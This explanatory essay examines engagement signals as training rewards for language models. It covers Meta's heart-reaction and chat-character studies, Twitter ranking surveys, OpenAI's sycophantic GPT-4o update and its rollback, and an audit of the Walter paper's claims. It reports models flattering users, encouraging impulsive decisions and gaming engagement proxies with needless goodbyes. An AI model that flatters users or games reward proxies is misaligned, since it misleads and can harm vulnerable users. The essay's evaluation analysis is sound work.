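They therefore ran a separate test with 46 crowd workers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst. The workers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. This gap is small for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories, so what the reward model learned from Reddit votes carries over only weakly to other readers and to machine-written stories.

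That comparison also can't show whether training on the votes would improve a model's stories. The top story could beat the bottom one because the bottom one is unusually bad, even if the top one is no better than average. Comparing the top story with one chosen at random would measure how much selecting by votes improves quality.

### Meta's Love reactions

The Love reaction study by Han and colleagues is the most informative public example because it has evidence from both ordinary model changes and models trained on the signal. The researchers chose hearts, although only 0.1% of messages receive one, partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

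That is individual-level evidence, and cheerful users may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the largest gain in the study, 0.028 percentage points, would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

The researchers used their reward model to score ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. Across the versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reaction rate in a live test. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but the relationship is clearly strong.

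The 0.95 correlation is good evidence that the reward model's score predicts whether users will give a new version of the chatbot more hearts, as long as that version comes from ordinary development. It doesn't measure whether the replies were more accurate or more useful, because both variables concern hearts. It also can't show what happens when a model is trained to raise the score, because none of the ten models were trained that way.

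The three chatbots that Han and colleagues trained with different weights on predicted hearts do show that:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's average Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Love reactions in the live test | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
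| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The Love score rose by 18% and 33%, both within the margin of error of the live gains. So the reward model still predicted hearts reasonably well, even for models trained to score highly on it. But the helpfulness score fell, and a developer who checked only whether the reward model still predicted engagement would have missed this.

The smaller gain is less certain than the larger one. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the calculation assumes that prompts are independent, although one user can send many. If clustering by user raised the variance by just 20% (a design effect of 1.2), the smaller gain would no longer be statistically significant. The 28% gain would remain significant with much more clustering.

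The fall in helpfulness is easier to interpret as a win rate than as a percentage, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. If the scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's reply to the heavily trained model's about 56% of the time, and to the lightly trained model's about 52% of the time. These win rates are estimates from a reward model, and all three models had also been trained to raise the reward model's score. The study reports no human ratings of quality.

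Other changes suggest why the trained models received more hearts. Their replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which fits with users often giving hearts at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues saw repeated needless goodbyes only in the heavily trained model, but the lightly trained one already used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. They conclude that the Love score is useful only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

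### Training at several strengths

Han and colleagues varied the weight on engagement and measured the results, which is the right way to find out whether engagement can serve as a reward. Their method mainly needs an independent measure of quality. To test the Bluesky claim, the developer could train models with five different weights on engagement, from zero to well above the weight planned for release. The model with zero weight gets otherwise identical training, so that engagement is the only difference. Each weight needs at least three runs with different seeds, and the developer should save early checkpoints in case quality peaks within the first few dozen steps.

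Every model then writes posts about the same held-out articles, and people who don't know which model wrote each post rate its accuracy and clarity separately. A randomised live test measures engagement. Predicted engagement is easier to obtain, but using it instead would hide any failure of the reward model to predict real reactions.

The developer plots each run as a point, with change in engagement on the horizontal axis and change in quality on the vertical axis. The relative effect for a run is the slope of the line from the origin to its point.

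- If quality rises all the way past the planned weight, engagement is a reasonable reward at that weight.
- If quality rises and then falls, the developer should train less than the weight at which it peaks.
- If quality stays flat, training has made the posts more popular without making them better.
- If quality falls from the start, engagement is the wrong reward, however well it correlates with quality in ordinary posts.

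Accuracy and clarity may follow different curves, in which case the limit comes from whichever falls first.

The earlier figures were a standard error of 0.06 points for 200 articles with three raters each, and a standard deviation of 0.1 points between training runs. If those figures hold and the five weights raise engagement by 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, a straight line fitted to 15 runs would estimate the total change in quality to within about 0.17 points. The difference between any two weights would have a margin of error of about 0.19 points, so the plot could miss a small peak. The test would need about 9,000 ratings, and the training would take about five hours at the speed Krishnan and Evans report for Walter.

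The developer should test the chosen model again on new articles, as with any choice among versions. If quality is still rising at the highest weight plotted, the plot gives no evidence about higher weights.

The result also covers only one product and one engagement signal. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the heart-drug trial's influence, argues that doctors wrongly applied the trial's findings to patients with heart conditions it had not covered. Similarly, a developer who finds that likes work as a reward for news posts on Bluesky would have to repeat the test before training a chatbot on heart reactions.

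## Running live tests and deciding on release

A live test shows how people respond to a model while using the product for their own reasons, unlike raters and fact-checkers, who are paid to read posts. Suppose the developer runs a news feed on Bluesky, which lets outsiders offer their own feeds. An A/B test would assign each subscriber at random to see posts from either the trained model or the reference policy.

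### What random assignment adds

Because chance alone decides which model each user sees, the two groups of users start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has recorded. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the model caused the difference. Comparing likes before and after a release can't show that the model caused a change, since an election after the release could raise likes whatever the model wrote.

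A live test can also expose problems that a study of single outputs misses. A chatbot user's next message depends on the last reply, and users may be irritated by the tenth turn by a habit they found charming at first.

A live test that records only likes, replies and return visits measures the model's effect on engagement but not the quality of its content. A feed full of invented figures could score higher on such a test than an accurate one, and adding more subscribers would only make that result more certain.

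### What Twitter users said they wanted

In Twitter's internal A/B tests, people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when it showed them in date order. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked users whether they wanted the tweets that this ranking picked.

The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that participants couldn't read them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one. "Yes" scored 1, "indifferent" 0 and "no" −1. Because each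 participant rated tweets from both timelines, a tendency to rate generously would raise the scores of both.

Overall, participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the tweets in date order. Among political tweets, they rated the engagement-ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

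A developer who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that users mildly approved of the ranking. Developers of a news feed should therefore choose topics before the test and report survey results for each one. The study is a limited guide to training, because Twitter was ranking tweets that people had already written, and the figures on time spent came from different experiments with different users.

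Newer evidence suggests that the choice of engagement signal matters. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter). Participants said how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that participants followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. For posts that X's ranking promoted, the correlation was −0.15.

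The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue, and that X's ranking then shows them more posts to argue with. They recorded only 961 engagement events whose posts had value labels, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, so the finding may depend on about 65 replies. The finding is still a reason to worry about Walter's reward, which counts a reply as four likes.

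### The case against surveys

People who trust engagement data can fairly reply that surveys are biased too. Respondents may give answers that make them look good or that they think the researcher wants. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have tired of answering questions about twenty tweets. Their sample was also younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a national election survey. In their sample, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democratic, compared with 33% and 43% in the national survey.

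Giving people what they ask for can also have drawbacks. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each participant from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side was about the same.

Random assignment removes some of these biases. If everybody overstates their satisfaction by ten points, the difference between the two groups is unchanged. Biases that depend on the model remain. A flattering chatbot may put people in a generous mood when the survey appears, which is one reason to have fact-checkers as well. A new model may also appeal most to the people who answer surveys.

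The developer can partly correct for who answers by weighting. Suppose the software asks a random sample of subscribers whether a post was worth their time:

| | Share of subscribers | Share who answer | "Yes", trained model | "Yes", reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily readers | 20% | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Occasional readers | 80% | 10% | 50% | 55% |

Out of every 1,000 people asked, 80 daily readers and 80 occasional readers answer. The raw averages are 65% for the trained model and 62.5% for the reference policy, so the trained model appears to be ahead. Dividing each answer by its group's response rate gives an occasional reader's answer four times the weight of a daily reader's. The averages become

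trained model: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%

reference policy: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 55% = 58%

and the trained model is behind.

The developer must sort people into these groups by how often they read before the test, because the trained model might turn occasional readers into daily ones. Weighting also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If the occasional readers who dislike the new posts ignore the survey, the corrected figure will still be too high. Paying a random sample of non-responders to answer gives some idea of how different they are.

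### Designing the test

The survey should ask one question about one post and go to a small random share of subscribers, perhaps 5% a day. Asking everybody would annoy people and might change how they read. The developer can also compare surveyed subscribers with those who never see a survey to check whether being asked affects engagement.

Even a short survey needs a lot of answers. If about 60% of people say a post was worth their time, ruling out a drop of two percentage points takes about

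n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.02² = 9,400

answers in each group, for an 80% chance of success when there is really no drop. With a 16% response rate, as in the table, the developer has to ask about 59,000 people per group, and weighting the answers raises that number further.

While the survey runs, fact-checkers review a random sample of the posts subscribers saw, without knowing which model wrote them. Sampling in proportion to views gives the error rate readers experience, which may be much higher than the error rate per post if false posts get more views.

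Expert review is harder for a chatbot because the model influences what people ask. Users of a warm, chatty model may start bringing it personal problems, which are harder to handle well than requests for recipes. If reviewers then find more bad advice, the model may have become worse at giving advice, or people may be asking it for more advice. Both are real effects of releasing the model. To separate them, the developer can have each model answer the same opening messages, taken from people who have not yet used either version.

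The test should also continue after the first week. People may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it within a month, or come to rely on a chatbot in a way that a seven-day test can't detect. Keeping a random 5% of users on the old model for two months allows a later comparison. The follow-up survey should go to everyone originally assigned, including those who left, because the people who stay are the most likely to be happy.

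*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, but it is a good reason not to count extra use as a benefit without checking.

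### Meta's eight releases

Nie and colleagues published an unusually detailed record of live tests. After Meta launched its chat characters in July 2024, the team released eight more versions and ran a seven-day A/B test of each, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. They measured engagement breadth, the average share of days on which an assigned user engaged, and engagement depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all.

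The last two columns below show how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old version's, on prompts from users and from internal testers:

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
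| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions raised both measures, but their detailed results show that only six did. Version 8 lost a little breadth, and version 12 lost depth. Both gains were statistically significant for versions 10, 11, 13 and 14.

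This is still a strong record of raising engagement, but not all of the increase came from better text. Version 9 introduced image generation and gained 1.7% in breadth over a text-only version, the same as its total gain. In version 10, the chatbot began sending pictures without being asked, and the team calls this the main driver of that version's engagement.

Depth can also mislead on its own, because it leaves out users who didn't engage. Suppose 50 light users send 2 messages each and 50 heavy users send 20, for an average of 11. If a new version drives away 10 of the light users and everyone else sends as many messages as before, the average among the remaining 90 is 12. Depth has risen by 9% although total messages have fallen. Breadth would fall too, so it helps that Meta reports both.

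### Version 12 and the 65% limit

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts of any release but the worst live result. The reward model was trained on user traffic, and Nie and colleagues think training pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model overrated on user prompts. An improvement in conversation should mostly carry over to other people's prompts, but version 12's gain on user prompts did not.

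Version 12's two win rates were 27 points apart, while the next largest gap was 11 points, for version 14. That 27-point gap was a much more distinctive warning than the 70.7%.

Even so, the team's main response was to limit win rates to 65%, with 60% as the ideal. Past releases give little support for that limit. Applied to all eight, it would have stopped one failure and two of the biggest successes, versions 11 and 14, which exceeded 65% on user prompts and had the two largest gains in breadth. Across the seven releases other than version 12, the win rate on user prompts and the gain in breadth had a correlation of 0.85.

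Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit and that their success validates it, but version 14 exceeded it by winning 68.1%. Elsewhere they describe the constraint as staying below 70%. A limit of 70%, or a rule against gaps of more than 20 points, would have caught only version 12, and it is easy to choose a threshold that catches a single failure after seeing it. Even that failure is slightly uncertain, since the 95% interval for the loss of depth runs from −5.6% to −0.2%. Either threshold is best used as a prompt to investigate.

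### Why Meta didn't train directly on thumbs-up

The team also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, these models' scores correlated well with those of the main reward model. Nie and colleagues nevertheless decided against using them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because they had found four biases:

- Users often don't react to an early clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
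- Users tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor rewards pleasantries. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned its needless goodbyes from hearts in much the same way.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so the predictor can do well by recognising the kind of conversation.
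- The predictor gives too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages and too little to the latest reply.

The last two biases affect every reply to a given message about equally, so they mostly cancel out when software compares those replies. But a predictor that has mainly learned to recognise happy customers is little help in choosing the better reply. The first two biases favour particular replies, so comparing replies doesn't remove them.

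Meta still uses the predicted reactions to help rank several candidate replies from the chatbot when the team picks examples for the next version to imitate. This limits how far training can optimize for the predictions, though it passes on some of the same biases.

Nie and colleagues defined success as engagement throughout this work, but they also tracked other measures. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions, as judged by a language model, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Scores on one programming test fell from 70% in version 8 to 56% in version 14. That drop hardly matters for a chat character, but it shows that an ability can decline while engagement rises. The researchers report no survey asking users whether the conversations were worth having.

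### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

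In an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The update had gone through OpenAI's usual review. Offline tests, which don't involve live users, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges its A/B tests by side-by-side preferences, usage patterns and thumbs ratings, so this result depended partly on the same ratings that training had just begun to reward.

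OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this one felt slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Its release process had no test for it. The company had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' unease, and it released the update because users had liked it.

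By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy and improve its A/B tests. It would treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to publish known limitations with each update and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

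### What journalists found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. They reported that by April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users, and four employees said that people preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI mentions only "usage patterns".

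The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy before the release. If so, some staff had identified the problem by name, and OpenAI's statement is true only in a narrow sense.

The A/B test may have correctly measured what most users liked, since the complaints came from vocal users who may not have been typical. A bigger test of the same kind might have produced the same result with more confidence. A direct test for sycophancy would have been more useful. For instance, users could present poor business ideas while reviewers count how often the model praises those ideas. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

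Restoring the old version, released in late March, didn't solve the problem because it was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one can miss a fault that both share, so some comparisons should include an older model.

A 2026 Wall Street Journal article, carried by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, traces GPT-4o's appeal to updates that OpenAI trained on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers. People involved in the training said the company credited the model with big increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. By the time the article appeared, 13 lawsuits were under way over suicides, breakdowns and, in at least one case, a killing.

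OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. The company's public explanation was that few people still used the model, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also cited the difficulty of containing its potential for harm. Some users were distraught, including one who said the model had talked him out of suicide, and a survey of the users who still liked it would probably have given it excellent scores.

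ABC News reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) that several US states served OpenAI with a subpoena in June 2026. The states' requests included documents on user engagement, retention and sycophancy, according to the Journal's list, quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026).

### Writing the decision rule

OpenAI had to decide how much the testers' unease counted after it already knew that the numbers were good. By then a team has usually spent months on the update, and people who want to release it can find a reason to discount the one bad result. A rule written before the test makes that harder. For the Bluesky feed, it might look like this:

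| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Unsupported posts may have risen by more than three per hundred | Don't release, whatever happened to engagement |
| Accuracy holds up, but the share of "worth my time" answers may have fallen by more than two points | Find out which topics or readers account for it, fix the problem and test again |
| Accuracy and survey answers hold up, but engagement falls | Release if the company can afford the loss |
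| All the measurements are good, but expert testers object | Pause for a targeted test of what they object to |

"May have" means that the 95% interval includes a fall or rise of that size, so the new model passes only if the test rules out such a change. Ruling out an increase of three unsupported posts per hundred takes about 1,700 articles if fact-checkers reach different verdicts on the two models' posts for 20% of articles.

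The qualitative veto in the last row will sometimes stop a good update. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 15% of the good ones. They would object to 4 faulty updates and about 14 good ones, so nearly four in five objections would be false alarms.

If each objection blocked the update, the company would lose 14 good releases to prevent 4 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad release does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a good one does good. A bad release probably doesn't do that much harm in a celebrity gossip feed, but it easily could in a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use, some of them in a crisis.

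Pausing does much less harm. Suppose the targeted test catches 90% of the faulty updates and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. For every 100 updates, the company would then pause 18, stop 3 or 4 bad releases and lose fewer than one good one. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so at these rates it would pause about once a year. The rates are invented, but they would have to be far worse for a week's delay to seem a serious loss compared with what happened in April 2025.

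The number of testers who must object to trigger a pause also matters. If one objection from any of ten testers is enough, and each independently objects to 5% of good updates, they will stop 40% of good updates. Requiring two objections cuts this to 9%. If each tester notices 40% of faulty updates, at least two will still object to 95% of them.

These figures assume that the testers decide separately, so each should write down a verdict before discussing the model with the others. They should also give examples, because a developer can test for a specific problem like "it flatters me when I'm wrong" but not for "it feels off". A tester who can't yet explain the problem should still be able to object, but should then spend the first day of the pause looking for examples.

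The developer can measure the false-alarm rate by occasionally giving testers the current model and telling them that it may be a new version. Objections to changes that don't exist are false alarms. If the testers object to half of these dummy versions, the developer should require more objections or find better testers before the next real update is ready for release.

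## Auditing a published claim of improved quality

Krishnan and Evans write in their abstract that Walter's results show "significant improvements in content quality and training stability", and they leave a comprehensive evaluation to future work. Their evidence is a comparison of the model before and after 200 steps of training, on six prompts. Three were synthetic, such as the headline "Apple Announces New iPhone Features", and three were real articles.

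| Measure | Untrained model | Trained model | Relation to the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete posts | 67% | 100% | Not in the reward, but depends on the length limit |
| Social media format (1–5) | 2.8 | 4.5 | The reward favours posts that resemble popular ones |
| "Engagement quality" (1–5) | 3.1 | 4.7 | Asks what the reward tries to predict |
| Repetitive posts | 28% | 17% | Training penalises repetition directly |
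| Training stability | 65% | 98% | Describes the training, not the posts |

Krishnan and Evans don't say who gave the scores or whether the raters knew which model had written each post. They list human evaluation among their plans, so they probably scored the posts themselves. They also don't say whether the model had already seen the three real articles in training. But they printed many of the posts, so outsiders can check some of the figures.

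### Two more complete posts

On six prompts, 67% is four complete posts and 100% is six, so the improvement is two posts. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap this large if both models were equally likely to finish a post. Two of the 12 posts were incomplete, and the chance that both would come from the untrained model is (6/12) × (5/11) = 0.23. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction gives p = 0.45.

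The usual margin of error is useless here because it depends on √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when every post is complete. It would put the trained model's true completion rate at exactly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars for small tests and recommends more suitable methods. An exact 95% interval runs from 54% to 100% for the trained model and from 22% to 96% for the untrained one.

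The printed examples don't match the percentages either. Krishnan and Evans describe four of the untrained model's six posts as incomplete, which would make its completion rate 33%. Two of the trained model's posts also stop mid-sentence, one at "It's a". If those posts ended there, the count is two complete posts before training and four after (p = 0.57). If Krishnan and Evans shortened them for printing, the count is two before and six after (p = 0.06), which would be better evidence than the published figure.

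The length limit may explain much of the difference. The recommended settings limit a model to 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words. The untrained model tended to write something closer to an article, and its text about one business story ran to several paragraphs. The limit cuts off text that long regardless of its quality, and an instruction to write two sentences might have prevented the problem without any training. Krishnan and Evans also list "proper 150-token responses" among the improvements, but a post that stops exactly at the limit has probably been cut off.

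In earlier runs, they trained the model with a limit of 80 tokens and then let it write 150, which led to repetition and unfinished posts. In their note on the problem, they attribute complete posts, less repetition and better quality to the corrected limit. The correction may explain why this run beat the earlier ones, but it can't explain why the trained model beat the untrained one, which was never trained with an 80-token limit.

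### Averages that six scores can't produce

Six whole-number scores can't average 3.1, the untrained model's figure for engagement quality. Their average must be a multiple of one-sixth, and the closest possible values are 3.00 and 3.17, which round to 3.0 and 3.2. 28% of six posts can't be repetitive either, because one post is 17% and two are 33%.

Researchers who look for errors in published results call this the GRIM test. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) explains that the test works only when the data are whole numbers and the sample size is known. Krishnan and Evans may have used half points, averaged several raters or measured the repeated share of each post.

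They may also have generated more posts than they mention. The first four rows of the table would all fit 18 posts per model, for example three per prompt. The completion result would then be 12 out of 18 against 18 out of 18, with p = 0.02. But posts from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the evidence would be weaker than that p-value suggests. Stating the number of posts and raters in the paper would have settled this.

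### Format and "engagement quality"

The rise in the format score is believable, because the untrained model wrote plain summaries and the trained one wrote short headlines with emojis and hashtags. Whether the new format is better depends on the standard. Krishnan and Evans say that one post, about a photo gallery of Chongqing, China, has "perfect social media format", but it is about 460 characters long, which exceeds Bluesky's limit at the time of 300.

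The paper defines engagement quality as "overall engagement potential". The score is therefore somebody's guess about how people would react, and a rise from 3.1 to 4.7 does not show whether the posts were accurate or clear. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated one chatbot clearly more engaging than another but no more helpful.

Krishnan and Evans express the gains as percentages, such as a 60.7% improvement in format. Percentages mean little on a scale whose lowest score is 1. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the format score would rise from 1.8 to 3.5, a 94% improvement.

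### Repetition and stability

Training penalises repetition, so less repetition mainly shows that the penalty worked. Krishnan and Evans's comments on the example posts are also less favourable than the figures. They describe one of the untrained model's posts as repetitive, a severe case with an endless string of "#SpaceX" hashtags, and mention milder repetition in three of the trained model's posts. Training may have removed the worst repetition while making mild repetition more common.

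The "training stability" row is harder to interpret, since the untrained model had no training to measure. Elsewhere, Krishnan and Evans give 65% as the figure for their original training method, so the row seems to compare two methods, but they don't define the percentage. Verma argues that a single seed can be enough when researchers can bound the variation from within one trial, as with a model's speed, but not for claims about stability.

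They also report a 73% reduction in the variance of advantages, which are each post's score relative to its group. This variance is 1 in nearly any group whose rewards differ and 0 in a group whose rewards are all equal, so a 73% reduction could mean that nearly three-quarters of the groups had stopped providing any signal, as happened when Walter collapsed. They may have measured something else, but without a definition, readers can't tell whether the reduction is an improvement.

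### Which company bought which?

None of the measures covers accuracy. Krishnan and Evans print three versions of a post about the food delivery company DoorDash buying its British rival Deliveroo for $3.9 billion. The untrained model got the headline right but then wrote that "DoorDash is getting a big offer from Deliveroo", which swaps the buyer and the seller. After 200 steps of training, the model wrote that a $3.9 billion deal was coming to the UK with Deliveroo, and that it couldn't wait to see what would happen. This version no longer contained the error, but it also didn't say who was buying whom.

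The third version came after 15 more steps with Unsupervised Environment Design, a method that picks harder prompts for the model to practise on. This post reversed the deal again and added that the price was "like buying 3.9 billion cookies". Krishnan and Evans present it as a success because it restored specific details and had a more creative voice.

A fact-checker would reject the first and third posts and might pass the second. A reader of the second post still couldn't say what had happened, so the Bluesky claim needs both its accuracy test and its test of whether people understand the main point. Walter also has little information to help it get details right, because its prompt contains only the article's link, headline and description.

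Krishnan and Evans say they supplement engagement with "quality constraints". Their code's checks for low quality reject posts that are under ten characters, less than three-quarters letters, or refusals to answer. All three versions of the DoorDash post would probably pass. Krishnan and Evans also write that adding the harder prompts gives better final performance than either method alone, but they report no figures. They list tests of the separate components as future work, and their settings template leaves the harder prompts switched off.

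### Disclosure and follow-up

Krishnan and Evans deserve credit for how much they disclosed. Below the results, they call the figures "qualitative observations rather than statistically validated claims" and say that the sample is small. They describe the collapse, the repeated instructions and the penalties that backfired, and they include rewards and examples. Many papers about successful training runs leave such problems out. The main fault is in the abstract, which calls the improvements significant. A fairer summary would be that, on six prompts, the trained model's posts looked more like social media posts.

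The larger evaluation does not seem to have appeared. Krishnan reused Walter's similarity reward in a second project, Varro, which trains a small model to predict the next day's news. In *Prediction is hard, especially about the future*, a September 2025 essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan acknowledges that two texts can be similar but have opposite meanings, and that a similar text can still be bad. The DoorDash posts are a good example of the first problem.

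Krishnan reports that Varro more or less worked, but adds that a small sample or noise might explain the result. The essay gives the best run a "quality" score of 0.643, which seems to be a score for format. Format made up about a quarter of the run's reward, so the score has the same weakness as Walter's figures. Varro's one useful observation is that the run that stayed closest to its starting model scored only 0.242, while the best days had a KL divergence of 7 to 9, far above Walter's target of 0.01.

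### A better prompt for the untrained model

A larger study would still be misleading if the untrained model had a poor prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that most had significantly underreported the model's score before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did in a standard evaluation. Better prompts, suitable sampling settings and an adequate output limit could have produced the same gains without training.

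*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to doubt many reported gains: unequal budgets, models that learn to guess when they would once have declined to answer, and test questions that were already in the training data.

Some gains remain under stricter tests. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports improvements of 5.5 to 9.7 percentage points on reasoning problems, even after controls removed several ways length or formatting could inflate a model's score.

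For Walter, the better prompt might ask for one post of at most 300 characters, in complete sentences, using only facts from the supplied material, and include three good posts as examples. The developer should refine it on articles outside the test, with as much care as went into the reward. If the untrained model with this prompt does worse than the trained model, training has added something that clear instructions don't provide. The developer should also try the prompt on the trained model, which may benefit too.

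### Imitating the popular posts

Walter's reward favours posts that resemble popular ones. The developer can get such posts more simply by fine-tuning the untrained model on the popular posts themselves, so that it learns to predict their text word by word. Krishnan and Evans list this among their planned comparisons.

If the reward-trained model does better, generating new posts and scoring them improved on imitation alone. A tie would suggest that the more complicated method is unnecessary, but it wouldn't show that engagement is useless, because engagement determined which posts the imitation model was trained on. Fine-tuning another copy on randomly chosen posts would separate the benefit of popular posts from the benefit of seeing any Bluesky posts.

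### Shuffling the engagement scores

The most revealing comparison is with a second model, trained on the same posts but with the same engagement weights assigned to them at random. This model still learns to resemble Bluesky posts, and it gets the same penalties, prompts and number of steps, but it has no information about which posts people liked. If it does as well as the original, the likes contributed nothing.

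In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families. Walter is built on a small model from the same Qwen2.5 series, which is a good reason to run a control with random rewards.

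Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can help. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a quirk of the training algorithm that amplifies habits the model already has. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the gains came from test problems Qwen had memorised, and reports that only correct rewards gave consistent gains on a clean test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the question open and adds a third explanation, that badly assigned rewards do less harm to stronger models.

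Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. Their results also varied widely between runs. In one set of 16 runs with random rewards, a model that started at 13.5% accuracy gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run reached 80%. A developer who trained one model with real likes and got a result like that could easily credit the likes. The shuffled control therefore needs several runs too, each with a different shuffle, in case one shuffle happens to give the highest weight to an unusually good or bad post.

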